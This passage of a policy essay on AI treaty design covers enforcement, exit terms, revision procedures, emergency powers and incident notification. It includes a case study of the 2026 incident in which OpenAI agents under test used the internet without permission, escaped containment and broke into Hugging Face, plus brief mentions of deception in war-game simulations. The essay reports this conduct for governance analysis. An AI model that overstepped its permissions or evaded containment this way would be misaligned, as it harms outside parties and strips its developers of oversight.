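In Syria, votes in the UN Security Council obstructed enforcement. The government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. In October 2017, investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed it for a nerve gas attack that April. Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. Wasil notes that stronger measures failed in the Security Council, where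 Russia supported Syria. Inspectors gained much wider access only after the government fell in December 2024.

In Russia's case, governments mainly lacked the will to investigate. In May 2024 the United States concluded that Russia's army was using chemical weapons in Ukraine, and it imposed sanctions. By that November, according to Wasil, the OPCW had not officially investigated the alleged violations. It did find a banned riot-control agent in samples from a Ukrainian trench, but it did not try to establish who had used it. No member requested a challenge inspection of Russia, though any of them could have. Such an inspection can begin at twelve hours' notice, and Russia could not have vetoed it. Inspecting a war zone would have been difficult, and Russia might have refused entry, but even a refusal would have been useful evidence.

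If the United States or China broke an AI treaty, it could veto Security Council action against it, as Russia can, and few countries could bear the consequences of punishing either. Each would probably have to punish the other's breach by suspending its own compliance to the same extent, so the treaty should state which findings allow this, how far the injured party may exceed the limits, and how both return to them. For other members, the parties could agree in advance to cut off a violator's access to chips and cloud computing once inspectors confirm a serious breach, unless members vote to stop the penalty.

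### The terms of leaving

A state can escape a treaty's penalties by leaving the treaty, so the penalties can't deter a breach if the state would lose less by leaving. Canada was far above its limit on greenhouse gases under the Kyoto Protocol, and the penalty would have been to reduce its later emissions by the excess plus 30%. It gave a year's notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left two weeks before the first commitment period ended.

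A three-month notice period, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, could be too short for the countries that stay in an AI treaty. The departing state could spend those months installing chips and preparing code, all within the treaty's limits, and start training on the day it leaves. With 10,000 chips, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in 12 days. The other countries would have little more than a hundred days from the notice to negotiate, agree on sanctions or prepare their own response.

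Three months' notice could also be too long for a country that has just caught a rival cheating. If the country has to obey the limits until its notice runs out, the rival could use those 10,000 chips to finish seven more forbidden runs in the meantime.

The treaty could let a country suspend its limits within days of a confirmed breach by a rival, but require perhaps a year's notice from a country that wants to leave for its own reasons. Inspectors would stay for the whole year.

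Some duties can continue after a state has left. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but some older agreements let inspectors keep checking particular reactors and fuel. In 2009, six years after North Korea announced its exit, the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving. It also encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back nuclear material and equipment. An AI treaty could likewise require a departing state to return chips it received as a member, though the state would keep what it had learned about training models. The treaty could also require the state to accept inspections of its large data centres for two more years. Nobody could force it to admit the inspectors, but a refusal would give the other members a legal basis for sanctions.

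Harsh exit terms can also stop countries from joining. Suppose a government values a working treaty at 10 but sees a 30% chance that it will need to leave. If the penalty for leaving is 20, joining is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so it joins. If the penalty is 30, joining is worth −2, so it stays out. But deterring a member that could gain 25 by leaving to race would take a penalty of more than 25, which would keep the first government from joining.

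An exemption from the exit cost after another member's confirmed breach would help. If such breaches accounted for half of the 30%, joining would be worth 7 − 0.15 × 30 = 2.5 even with an exit cost of 30. The cautious government would then join, and the tempted one would stay. But the exemption is useful only if inspectors confirm breaches quickly. Otherwise, a government that rightly suspects a rival must either incur the exit cost or keep to the limits while the rival gets further ahead.

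## Revising the rules as fast as capability changes

Governments may also lose interest in a treaty that everyone obeys if its limits no longer cover the danger. Diplomats tend to need years to update such limits. In November 2013, the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to discuss weapons that attack without human control. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, and Brazil's ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

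AI tests become outdated much faster. In July 2025, Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A treaty signed in July 2025 that used this test to identify dangerous models would have needed a new test within 14 months.

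The weapons talks were slow partly because Russia and the United States want to remain free to develop such weapons, and partly because the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agreement. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty when first negotiated, but it could include a faster way to make later changes, as several existing treaties do. The Institute for Law & AI lists the rules for updating an AI body's mandate as an open question.

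### Four ways to change a rule without new ratifications

Normally, an amendment to a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and many states need their parliament's approval to do so. This can take years. At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, two thirds of the parties to the main safety convention had to accept each amendment. None of the amendments that governments adopted from 1966 onwards had taken effect by 1974, when they wrote a new convention.

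The new convention uses tacit acceptance, in which an amendment binds the parties unless enough of them object by a deadline. As IMO explains, the amendment takes effect on a set date without anyone having to ratify it. A committee adopts an amendment if two thirds of the parties voting approve it. It then fails only if more than a third of all parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half the world's tonnage. The parties normally have two years to object, but the committee can shorten this to one year, and the amendment takes effect six months after the deadline. After the attacks of September 2001, governments adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, which took effect in July 2004.

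ICAO, the UN aviation agency, is faster once it has voted. Two thirds of its 36-member Council can change the technical annexes to the aviation treaty. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a change becomes effective about four months later unless more than half of all member states disapprove, which has not happened in over 70 years. States are supposed to apply the change about eight months after adoption. But ICAO says a new standard typically takes about two years to get from first proposal to adoption. A state that cannot or will not comply with a standard can file a "difference", a notice that its rules depart from it.

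The Montreal Protocol lets its parties "adjust" the limits on any chemical it already covers. If they can't reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limit binds every party six months after formal notice. The 1987 text would have halved the use of the main chemicals by 1998. An adjustment in 1990 turned this into a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. The parties can't add a chemical this way. In June 1990 they adopted an adjustment for the chemicals already covered, which took effect in eight months, and an ordinary amendment for some new ones, which took 25.

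The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure for its lists of chemicals, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. A change recommended by the convention's Executive Council passes if no party objects within 90 days. If anyone objects, all the parties decide together, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. An approved change normally takes effect for everyone 180 days after formal notice.

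The parties first changed these lists after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok agents that October, and the Executive Council agreed in January 2019. Russia then objected, so the decision went to the annual conference, which approved the change in November 2019. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack and nearly 20 months after the proposal. Without Russia's objection, it could have taken effect about eight months sooner.

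| Procedure | Who votes | Who can opt out | Shortest usual time from decision to effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICAO annexes | Two thirds of the Council, unless a majority of all states disapproves | Any state, by filing a difference | About 4 months, and 8 before states must apply the change |
| IMO tacit acceptance | Two thirds of the parties voting in a committee, unless more than a third of all parties or half the world's tonnage objects | A party that objects by the deadline | About 18 months |
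| Montreal adjustments | Consensus, or two thirds with a majority of both developing and other countries | Nobody | About 6 months |
| Chemical weapons lists | The Executive Council, or two thirds of the parties voting if anyone objects | Nobody | About 9 months |

Opt-outs are tolerable in aviation because pilots can look up a country's different rule and adapt to it. In AI, an opt-out would give one country's laboratories a head start, and its rivals would soon want opt-outs too. The Montreal procedure is therefore the best model for an AI limit, but a simple two-thirds vote would not work. If the treaty needs the consent of both the United States and China, they will probably both insist on consenting to changes too, and either could then block a stricter limit by doing nothing.

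### When the fast procedure gets stuck

The IMO's dispute over climate rules shows that tacit acceptance can't make up for a lack of agreement. In April 2025, the organisation approved a draft framework that would set a fuel standard for ships and put a price on their emissions. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked its adoption that October, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). On 4 December 2026, the members postponed the decision again. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) attributes the delay to a handful of countries and says most countries supported the core design.

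Negotiators will now work on a new text, whose rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The IMO's Secretary-General defended the delay, saying that forcing a decision could make the rules harder to implement and verify. That concern is reasonable because members who lost a vote would still have to enforce the result on their own ships.

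Tacit acceptance may have made the adoption vote more contentious. Once two thirds have voted for a rule, a government that dislikes it can no longer block it by not ratifying, so it has to fight the rule before adoption. Opponents also disputed whether the procedure applied. Several delegations said that compulsory payments fall outside the part of the pollution treaty that the framework would amend, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). An AI treaty could avoid some of these disputes by stating exactly which numbers the fast procedure can change and how far, because governments would have accepted that range when they joined.

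### Rules that change without a vote

In all four procedures, the old rule stays in force until enough governments agree on a new one. A schedule reverses this. If the treaty lowers the compute limit every three months, each reduction takes effect unless enough governments agree to stop it. The Montreal Protocol worked this way from the start, with a freeze followed by cuts on fixed dates.

A schedule has to assume a rate of progress, which may be wrong. Suppose the limit falls by a factor of three each year to match the expected growth in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency grew 5.3-fold a year instead, the limit would be about three times too loose after two years. If it grew only 1.8-fold a year, the limit would be nearly three times too strict by then and stop harmless work.

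Test results can correct the schedule. If a model trained within the limit turns out to have a dangerous ability, the limit is too high, and the treaty should lower it automatically. If the treaty only requires a meeting, any change depends on governments being willing to meet. For example, the 1936 London Naval Treaty provided for a review conference in 1941, but by then several of its parties were at war.

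Some treaties instead set an expiry date, which forces governments to renegotiate. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a sample of international agreements. She found that states are more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they are unsure how its benefits will turn out and when they dislike risk, and less likely when renegotiation is costly.

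An AI treaty would involve great uncertainty, so her results suggest that governments would want a way to revisit it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is one of her main examples. Countries such as Italy and West Germany were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons forever, so the treaty ran for 25 years at first, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. A time limit can therefore help a treaty get started. But her data describe how states design agreements and don't show that flexible treaties restrain their members better. States may choose flexible terms when they are less committed.

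Expiry also helps any party that wants to race, because it only has to wait. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. It would be safer to let the schedule of cuts expire while the latest limit and the inspections continue. Governments would still have a reason to renegotiate, since a fixed limit slowly becomes outdated, but a party that refused would remain bound by it.

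### The escalator clause of 1936

Members of a treaty may want looser limits when a country outside it ignores them. The naval treaties between the world wars allowed for this. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage and the size of battleships, but in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. Britain, the United States and France signed a looser treaty in London in March 1936. Davis (1936), who had led the American delegation, told senators in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that countries had denounced the Washington treaty for its rigidity and that the new one "may be more enduring" because it was flexible. He was only partly right about the cause. By his own account, Japan wanted a fleet as large as the American and British ones, and a better procedure for revising the limits would not have given it that.

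The new treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14-inch calibre. The gun limit would rise automatically to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted it by 1 April 1937. By early 1937, the other main naval powers had agreed to 14 inches, and they pressed Japan not to be the only one opposing it, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Japan refused, and the limit rose. The United States then switched to 16-inch guns for its next battleships. Britain had planned around the stricter limit and kept the 14-inch guns it had already ordered, so its new battleships had smaller guns than the American ones.

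If a country outside the treaty exceeded the battleship size limit, an escalator clause allowed the parties to exceed it too, through a four-step procedure. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* gives the text.

1. A country outside the treaty authorises, builds or acquires a ship that exceeds the limits.
2. A party that wants to respond notifies the others and states exactly how far it intends to depart from the limits and why.
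3. The parties consult and try to keep the departure as small as possible.
4. Three months after the first notice, every party may depart from the limits, unless they have agreed otherwise.

By early 1938, Britain and the United States suspected that Japan was building larger battleships, and Japan refused to give information. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" but wanted to invoke the clause anyway. France could not confirm the construction either and warned of the consequences of the first departure from the treaty, according to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department. Japan had in fact begun building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, which displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns.

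Britain and the United States gave notice around the beginning of April. On 30 June they and France signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons, and it took effect the same day. The British minister, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that this was more than Britain wanted but the lowest figure they could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Hull had said in March that the United States did not want any upper limit, so the consultation did at least keep one in place.

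The clause let the parties revise the treaty in three months and kept them under a common limit. It also depended on evidence they did not have, and the new limit was still far below what Japan was building. The treaty had been in force for only about two years when war broke out in 1939 and Britain suspended its obligations, whereas the Washington treaty had lasted more than a decade. Because of the war, this case is a poor test of flexibility, but it does not support Davis's prediction.

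One country's departure from the rules can also encourage others to depart. The earlier London treaty, of 1930, also had an escalator clause, which Britain used to keep five old cruisers. Japan responded by keeping one of its own, as Saito informed Washington in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. One old cruiser hardly mattered, but a frontier training run carried out in response to another country's departure could.

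### A sample AI clause over two years

An AI treaty could combine these tools in a clause like the following.

1. No party may allow a training run above 10^25 FLOP. The limit falls by a quarter every three months for two years.
2. Every three months, inspectors test the most capable model trained within the limit. If it reaches an agreed danger score, the limit halves 30 days later.
3. Stopping or reversing a cut requires the votes of the United States, China and two thirds of the other parties.
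4. If inspectors confirm that an outsider has exceeded the limit, any party may ask for a higher one. After 30 days of talks, each party may go as far as the outsider did, unless they have agreed on less. The exception ends when the outsider stops.
5. After two years the schedule ends. The last limit stays in force until the parties agree on a new schedule.

Suppose a model needs 2 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the danger score when the treaty begins, so the first limit is half the dangerous amount. Algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and in month 6 new training methods triple it again all at once. (Nesov guessed that 2026 brought a gain of about this size.) In month 13, inspectors confirm a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP outside the treaty, and the parties agree to raise their own limit to 3 × 10^24. The outsider stops in month 18.

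The last two columns divide the largest permitted run by the compute that would reach the danger score at that time. A value above 1 means the treaty permits a dangerous model.

| Month | What happens | Limit in FLOP | Largest permitted run ÷ dangerous run | The same ratio with a fixed limit of 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The treaty begins | 10^25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | New methods arrive | 5.6 × 10^24 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
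| 8 | The limit halves after a test in month 7 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 12 | A scheduled cut | 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| 14 | The parties respond to the outsider | 3 × 10^24 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 18 | The outsider stops | 8.9 × 10^23 | 0.7 | 7.8 |
| 24 | The schedule ends | 5 × 10^23 | 0.7 | 13.5 |

The clause works much better than a fixed limit, which permits dangerous runs from month 6 onwards. Most of the tightening needs no vote. Neither superpower can block a cut to the limit alone, though each can block an increase. But for two months after the new methods arrive, a laboratory could legally train a dangerous model, and the parties would need emergency measures that leave the rule unchanged. A first limit of a quarter of the dangerous amount, instead of half, would have closed this gap but also stopped more harmless work.

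The escalator paragraph does the most damage. It gives every member four months to train a model above the danger score because one outsider has done so. An escalator made sense for battleships because a navy's own battleships did not threaten it, but an AI system that escapes control could harm the country that built it as much as any other. Five dangerous models are also worse than one, so it would be a mistake to apply an escalator to this limit.

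The parties could use the escalator only for precautionary limits set well below the danger score. If an outsider exceeded that score, they could respond with penalties and better defences. Some members might then leave, which the escalator was meant to prevent, but a treaty that let members exceed the danger score too would be of little value to those who stayed.

The final limit, in the last row, has a different problem. It would be hard to police because a hundred modern chips could reach it in about two months. With the schedule, the parties would at least know when they signed that they had about two years to agree on a limit that does not depend on compute.

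### What quick revision costs

Every revision gives companies and governments another chance to weaken the rules. The sample clause reduces this risk by making the limit easier to tighten than to loosen. The choice of tests is harder to protect, because a small technical change, such as giving a model less time for each task, can keep its score below the danger level without anyone voting for a looser limit. The body could run both the old and new tests for three months and use whichever result indicates more danger.

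Automatic changes may also surprise the parliaments that approved the treaty. In 2006, a US appeals court ruled that American courts could not enforce a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for a pesticide. The judges thought that treating the decision as law would raise constitutional doubts about letting an international body legislate for the United States. Legislatures could avoid this problem by approving a range in advance, such as any limit between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and requiring a new vote for changes outside it.

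Frequent changes can also leave members following different rules. In a 2013 paper, *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, ICAO's Council reported that states often could not keep up with amendments and that some provisions could be read in different ways, especially after translation. When states did report differences from ICAO's rules, ICAO sometimes took an average of 22 months after an amendment became applicable to publish them. The Council proposed that no annex change more than once a year.

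According to ICAO slides about one annex, fewer than 50 states replied to letters about amendments, so nobody knows whether many of the others comply. Inattention may therefore be part of the reason a majority has never disapproved an ICAO amendment. An AI body should require each party to confirm within a few weeks that it has added a new limit to its laboratories' licences.

ICAO's experience suggests that revising numbers is easier than adding new duties. In a 2022 paper, *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation*, the United States complained that some standards had start dates that were impossible to meet worldwide. Its examples included distress tracking for aircraft and 25-hour cockpit recorders, which required new equipment as well as new regulations. Lowering a compute limit from 4 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP requires neither,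 and the number needs no translation. Four such changes a year seem manageable, but four new definitions of a "training run" would not be.

### What should be hard to change

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a broad rule that is hard to change with lists that are easier to change. It bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, so using Novichok agents as weapons was illegal even before they appeared on a list. An AI treaty could similarly prohibit any system that people cannot reliably control, and use compute limits and test scores to show inspectors where to look. An outdated limit or score would then weaken the inspections without making a dangerous system legal.

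| Part of the treaty | How to change it |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose and general prohibition | Ratification by every party |
| Inspection rights, voting rules and exit terms | Ratification by every party |
| Definitions, such as what counts as a training run | A vote including both superpowers, at most once a year |
| Tests and danger scores | A vote of a technical committee, with old and new tests running side by side |
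| Compute limits | Automatic, by schedule and test results, within a range approved in advance |

Inspection rights should be hard to change, because a party under suspicion has the strongest reason to weaken them. But this means negotiators have to get them right at the start, as the IAEA's slow progress after Iraq suggests. Inspectors should still be able to adopt new equipment under their existing rights, without an amendment each time.

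The treaty should also cover more quantities than it needs to restrict at first. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could quickly tighten limits on chemicals already in the text but needed ratifications to add others. If an AI treaty covered only training compute, the parties would face the same delay when laboratories moved their effort elsewhere, as the superpowers moved theirs to warheads after SALT I. Negotiators could include reinforcement learning and the share of compute used for capabilities research in the original text, with limits too loose to constrain anyone. If the race moved to either area, the parties could tighten its limit within weeks.

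## Deciding in an emergency, and testing the design before signature

Tightening a limit within weeks is quick for a treaty, but some dangers leave less time, and even the sample clause had a two-month gap. The treaty has to specify who can act during such a gap and what they can do without a vote.

Most international organisations divide authority among four organs. An assembly of all members, which usually meets once a year, approves the budget and elects a board. The board has a few dozen members and takes most decisions. A director leads the technical staff, who check the facts. If an emergency decision had to wait for the yearly assembly, the delay would average six months. The IAEA's Board normally meets five times a year, so the average wait for a regular meeting is about five weeks, more than a third of a three-month lead. An AI board would need members who live near its headquarters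 and can meet within a day, as the members of the UN Security Council do.

### Voting rules

| Rule | Speed | Main danger | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus | Slow if anyone objects | A state can block action against itself | G20 |
| Majority | Fast | Powerful states that lose may ignore the result | IAEA Board, on most questions |
| Weighted votes | Fast if the largest members agree | The largest members judge themselves | International Monetary Fund, where the US has about a sixth of the votes and the biggest decisions need 85% |
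| Named vetoes | Fast if the veto holders agree | No action against them or their friends | UN Security Council |
| Action unless a vote stops it | Fastest | Mistakes take effect before anyone corrects them | Challenge inspections for chemical weapons |

Majority voting lets a board act against the wishes of a great power. In June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against. But majority voting does not prevent delay if the majority would rather keep negotiating. The Board first found Iran in breach in September 2005, nearly two years after inspectors had reported the breaches.

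The IAEA also reserves board seats for technically advanced countries. In practice, the outgoing Board gives 13 of the 35 seats to the members it considers most advanced in nuclear technology, including the leading country in each region. The assembly elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Countries that understand the technology are therefore always on the Board, and they have some reason to respect its decisions.

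An AI board could copy this, but the countries should be chosen by a formula, perhaps based on each country's share of AI computing power. An outgoing board may favour familiar members, and the ranking could change within a year. However, the reserved seats would go to the countries whose laboratories most need watching. A state under suspicion should be able to speak about its own case but not vote on it. The United States and China would probably refuse that rule for penalties, though they might accept it for alerts, which are not binding.

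The last rule in the table looks best for urgent inspections, provided opponents cannot obstruct them by blocking some other decision. The World Trade Organization adopts a ruling in a trade dispute unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But appointing its appeal judges still required consensus. The United States blocked appointments, and the appeals body stopped working in December 2019. To prevent this, an AI treaty should keep directors and inspectors in their posts until their successors take over.

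### What staff may do without a vote

Staff can act alone where a mistake is cheap and easy to undo. The treaty might divide decisions like this.

| Act | Who decides | Review afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request data from a laboratory or government | Technical staff | The board receives a monthly list |
| Warn governments of a danger | Director | The board examines the evidence within a week |
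| Inspect a declared site | Director | The board receives a report |
| Inspect an undeclared site | Director, unless three quarters of the board object within 12 hours | The board examines whether the suspicion was reasonable |
| Pause one training run for up to 30 days | Director and two of three independent experts | The board meets within three days and can end the pause |
| Declare a breach or impose penalties | Board | The accused state can appeal to arbitrators |

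The World Health Organization already lets its director declare an international emergency. In January 2020 its expert committee was divided over Covid-19, and the director waited a week before declaring one. In July 2022 another committee was divided over mpox, and he declared an emergency anyway. Governments may let one official make this decision because a declaration obliges them to do very little.

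A pause is more costly. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, idling 10,000 chips for 30 days wastes about $14 million. A fund to compensate laboratories for mistaken pauses would make the director less afraid to order one and governments less reluctant to grant the power to do so. The United States would probably still reject a foreign official's order to an American company, so the treaty could require the national regulator to impose the pause within a day of the director's request.

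Review can also be used to punish an independent director. In April 2002 the United States led an effort to remove José Bustani, the first head of the chemical weapons inspectorate. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Those 48 members were about a third of the membership, so a rule requiring two thirds of all members would have protected him.

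### Staff, pay and access to models

These powers are of little use if the staff cannot judge what a laboratory tells them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the EU's AI Office has unusually strong powers, including the power to commission independent evaluations with access to source code. But when its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to the Office.

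An international body would need about 15 people to keep three analysts on duty day and night, because a week has 168 hours and each person covers about 35 of them. That would take up about two fifths of a 36-person unit, leaving 21 people to test models and do everything else.

Pay is another difficulty. The UN sets professional salaries by comparison with the American federal civil service, and AI laboratories often pay experienced researchers several times as much. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank set their own pay scales, and an AI body could do the same for its technical posts. A hundred experts at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about the price of 1,700 advanced chips. National testing institutes could also lend staff with recent experience, though some of them might remain loyal to the governments they expect to return to.

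The body also needs access to unreleased models and computers to test them on. In the months before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office struggled to access some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Investigators also need AI tools that will carry out their requests. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, its team could not get American commercial models to help and used a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware.

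### Notification after the Hugging Face break-in

That break-in by agents OpenAI was testing is a good case for studying how quickly a warning reaches the people who need it. The dates below come from two OpenAI sources, its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who was told |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent use the internet without permission | Not the leaders who later handled the incident |
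| 27 June | An alert led responders to a security test, which they let continue | OpenAI's responders |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service | The developer of the software involved |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach by an AI agent it could not identify | The public and law enforcement |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach | Hugging Face |
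| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | The public |

Hugging Face had therefore disclosed the attack publicly before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and for four days each company had only part of the explanation. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

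It is less clear what governments knew. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), but Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026), but the FBI would not tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had notified federal authorities.

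OpenAI may have had no duty to report the incident under American state law. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company can hardly establish all of that on the first day. Herbosch considers the incident reportable in Europe, but CEP's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* points to an exemption in the AI Act for testing before a model reaches the market.

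An international channel, such as the one Washington and Beijing announced in September, would have needed several things that were missing in July.

- **A simple trigger.** A laboratory should report whenever an agent gets past the controls on a test, even if the model is unreleased and nobody has been harmed. OpenAI would then have had to send a notice by 6 July, five days before the break-in began.
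- **A short first notice that the sender can correct.** Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report once the danger has passed. Hugging Face itself revised its account on 27 and 30 July, according to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.
- **Someone to compare reports.** If Hugging Face's description of the attack had gone to every laboratory on 16 July, with a day to check it against their own records, OpenAI might have recognised its agents sooner.
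- **A route abroad.** California's law lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, in the text published by Counsel Stack. That list includes no foreign government.
- **A higher threshold for international warnings.** By one account, later disclosures involved tens of thousands of incidents, as Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, notes. If there were 30,000 a year and each took an hour to read, they would occupy about 18 analysts full time.

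The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already runs an AI incident monitor. But according to the AI Incident Database, the monitor collects cases automatically from news reports, so it cannot alert anyone to an incident before journalists report it.

Strict duties could make companies less open. Laseter, quoted in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), warns that regulation that discourages voluntary reporting could leave governments less informed. The treaty could reduce this danger by penalising late notices but never penalising a company on the basis of a prompt one. Voluntary disclosure can also be incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI hired outside reviewers but asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, although the first signs had appeared in May.

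A notice on 6 July might still have changed nothing. OpenAI's own responders thought they had fixed the problem, and the tests resumed the next day. Whoever received the notice would have needed the expertise to question that judgement and the authority to ask for a delay.

### A time budget

Suppose it takes 60 days to detect a breach, 30 to confirm it, 45 to decide what to do and 30 to carry out the response. That adds up to 165 days, while the lead at stake is about 90 days. These figures are all illustrative, but they aren't especially pessimistic. OpenAI, with full access to its own systems, took about eight weeks to get from its team's first observation to the discovery of 20 July. On 6 December, 138 days after OpenAI's announcement, the European Commission was still assessing the company's replies and had not opened a formal investigation (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing'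 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

| Cut | Days saved | Total if made in this order | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor large sites continuously: detection falls from 60 days to 30 | 30 | 135 | More false alarms, and states must reveal more |
| Accept weaker proof: confirmation falls from 30 to 10 | 20 | 115 | More innocent parties accused |
| Let the director order a temporary pause: decision falls from 45 to 5 | 40 | 75 | Governments are bound before they have agreed |
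| Agree on the response in advance: it falls from 30 to 10 | 20 | 55 | Less chance to fit the response to the case |

Bringing the total under 90 days takes at least three of these cuts, and one must be the faster decision, because the other three together still leave 95 days. In this example, then, better inspectors cannot make up for a slow board, and governments have to give up some consent in advance.

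Shortening investigations can produce many more false findings. Suppose inspectors investigate 20 suspicious sites a year, and four of them really are in breach. 30-day investigations would confirm all four and wrongly confirm 5% of the 16 innocent sites, or about one a year. Ten-day investigations would also confirm all four, but would wrongly confirm 25% of the innocent sites, or four a year, so half of their findings would be false. A ten-day finding could justify a pause with compensation, but sanctions or a rival's suspension of its own limits should wait for better evidence.

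The board could also debate the response while inspectors are still confirming the breach. With the original figures, that would save 30 days without lowering the standard of proof. But the suspect government would probably hear of the debate and could clear the site before the inspectors finished.

### What simulation exercises have found

Nobody has operated an AI inspectorate in a crisis, so designers have turned to games. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, in which players represent governments and AI companies racing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. An independent interviewer questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

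Players often made international agreements but found it hard to trust them, and deception was common. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Government policy was slow and usually reacted to events. Theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events in the games. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and a losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying it.

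Good outcomes almost always required coordination between rivals. The facilitators came to think that success depends on an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Such a guarantee would be a useful addition to a treaty on limits, because a government that expects a rival's AI to overthrow it has little reason to stop racing.

These findings are weak evidence about what real governments would do. They rest on the judgement of three people who ran the games. The game begins with a race, so it can't show whether a race is inevitable, and players risk nothing by starting a war. Even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, which suggests that they would portray Chinese leaders even less reliably. But MIRI's war games also produced repeated sabotage, and both sets of games are good at exposing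 situations that a draft doesn't cover.

An exercise for an AI treaty should take place while negotiators can still change the text, because exposing a fault does not ensure that it gets fixed. From January to August 2019, in an exercise called Crimson Contagion, American officials rehearsed their response to a fictional pandemic that began in China. The exercise exposed confusion about which agency was in charge, and the same confusion hampered the response to Covid-19 a few months later.

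### Five trials for a draft

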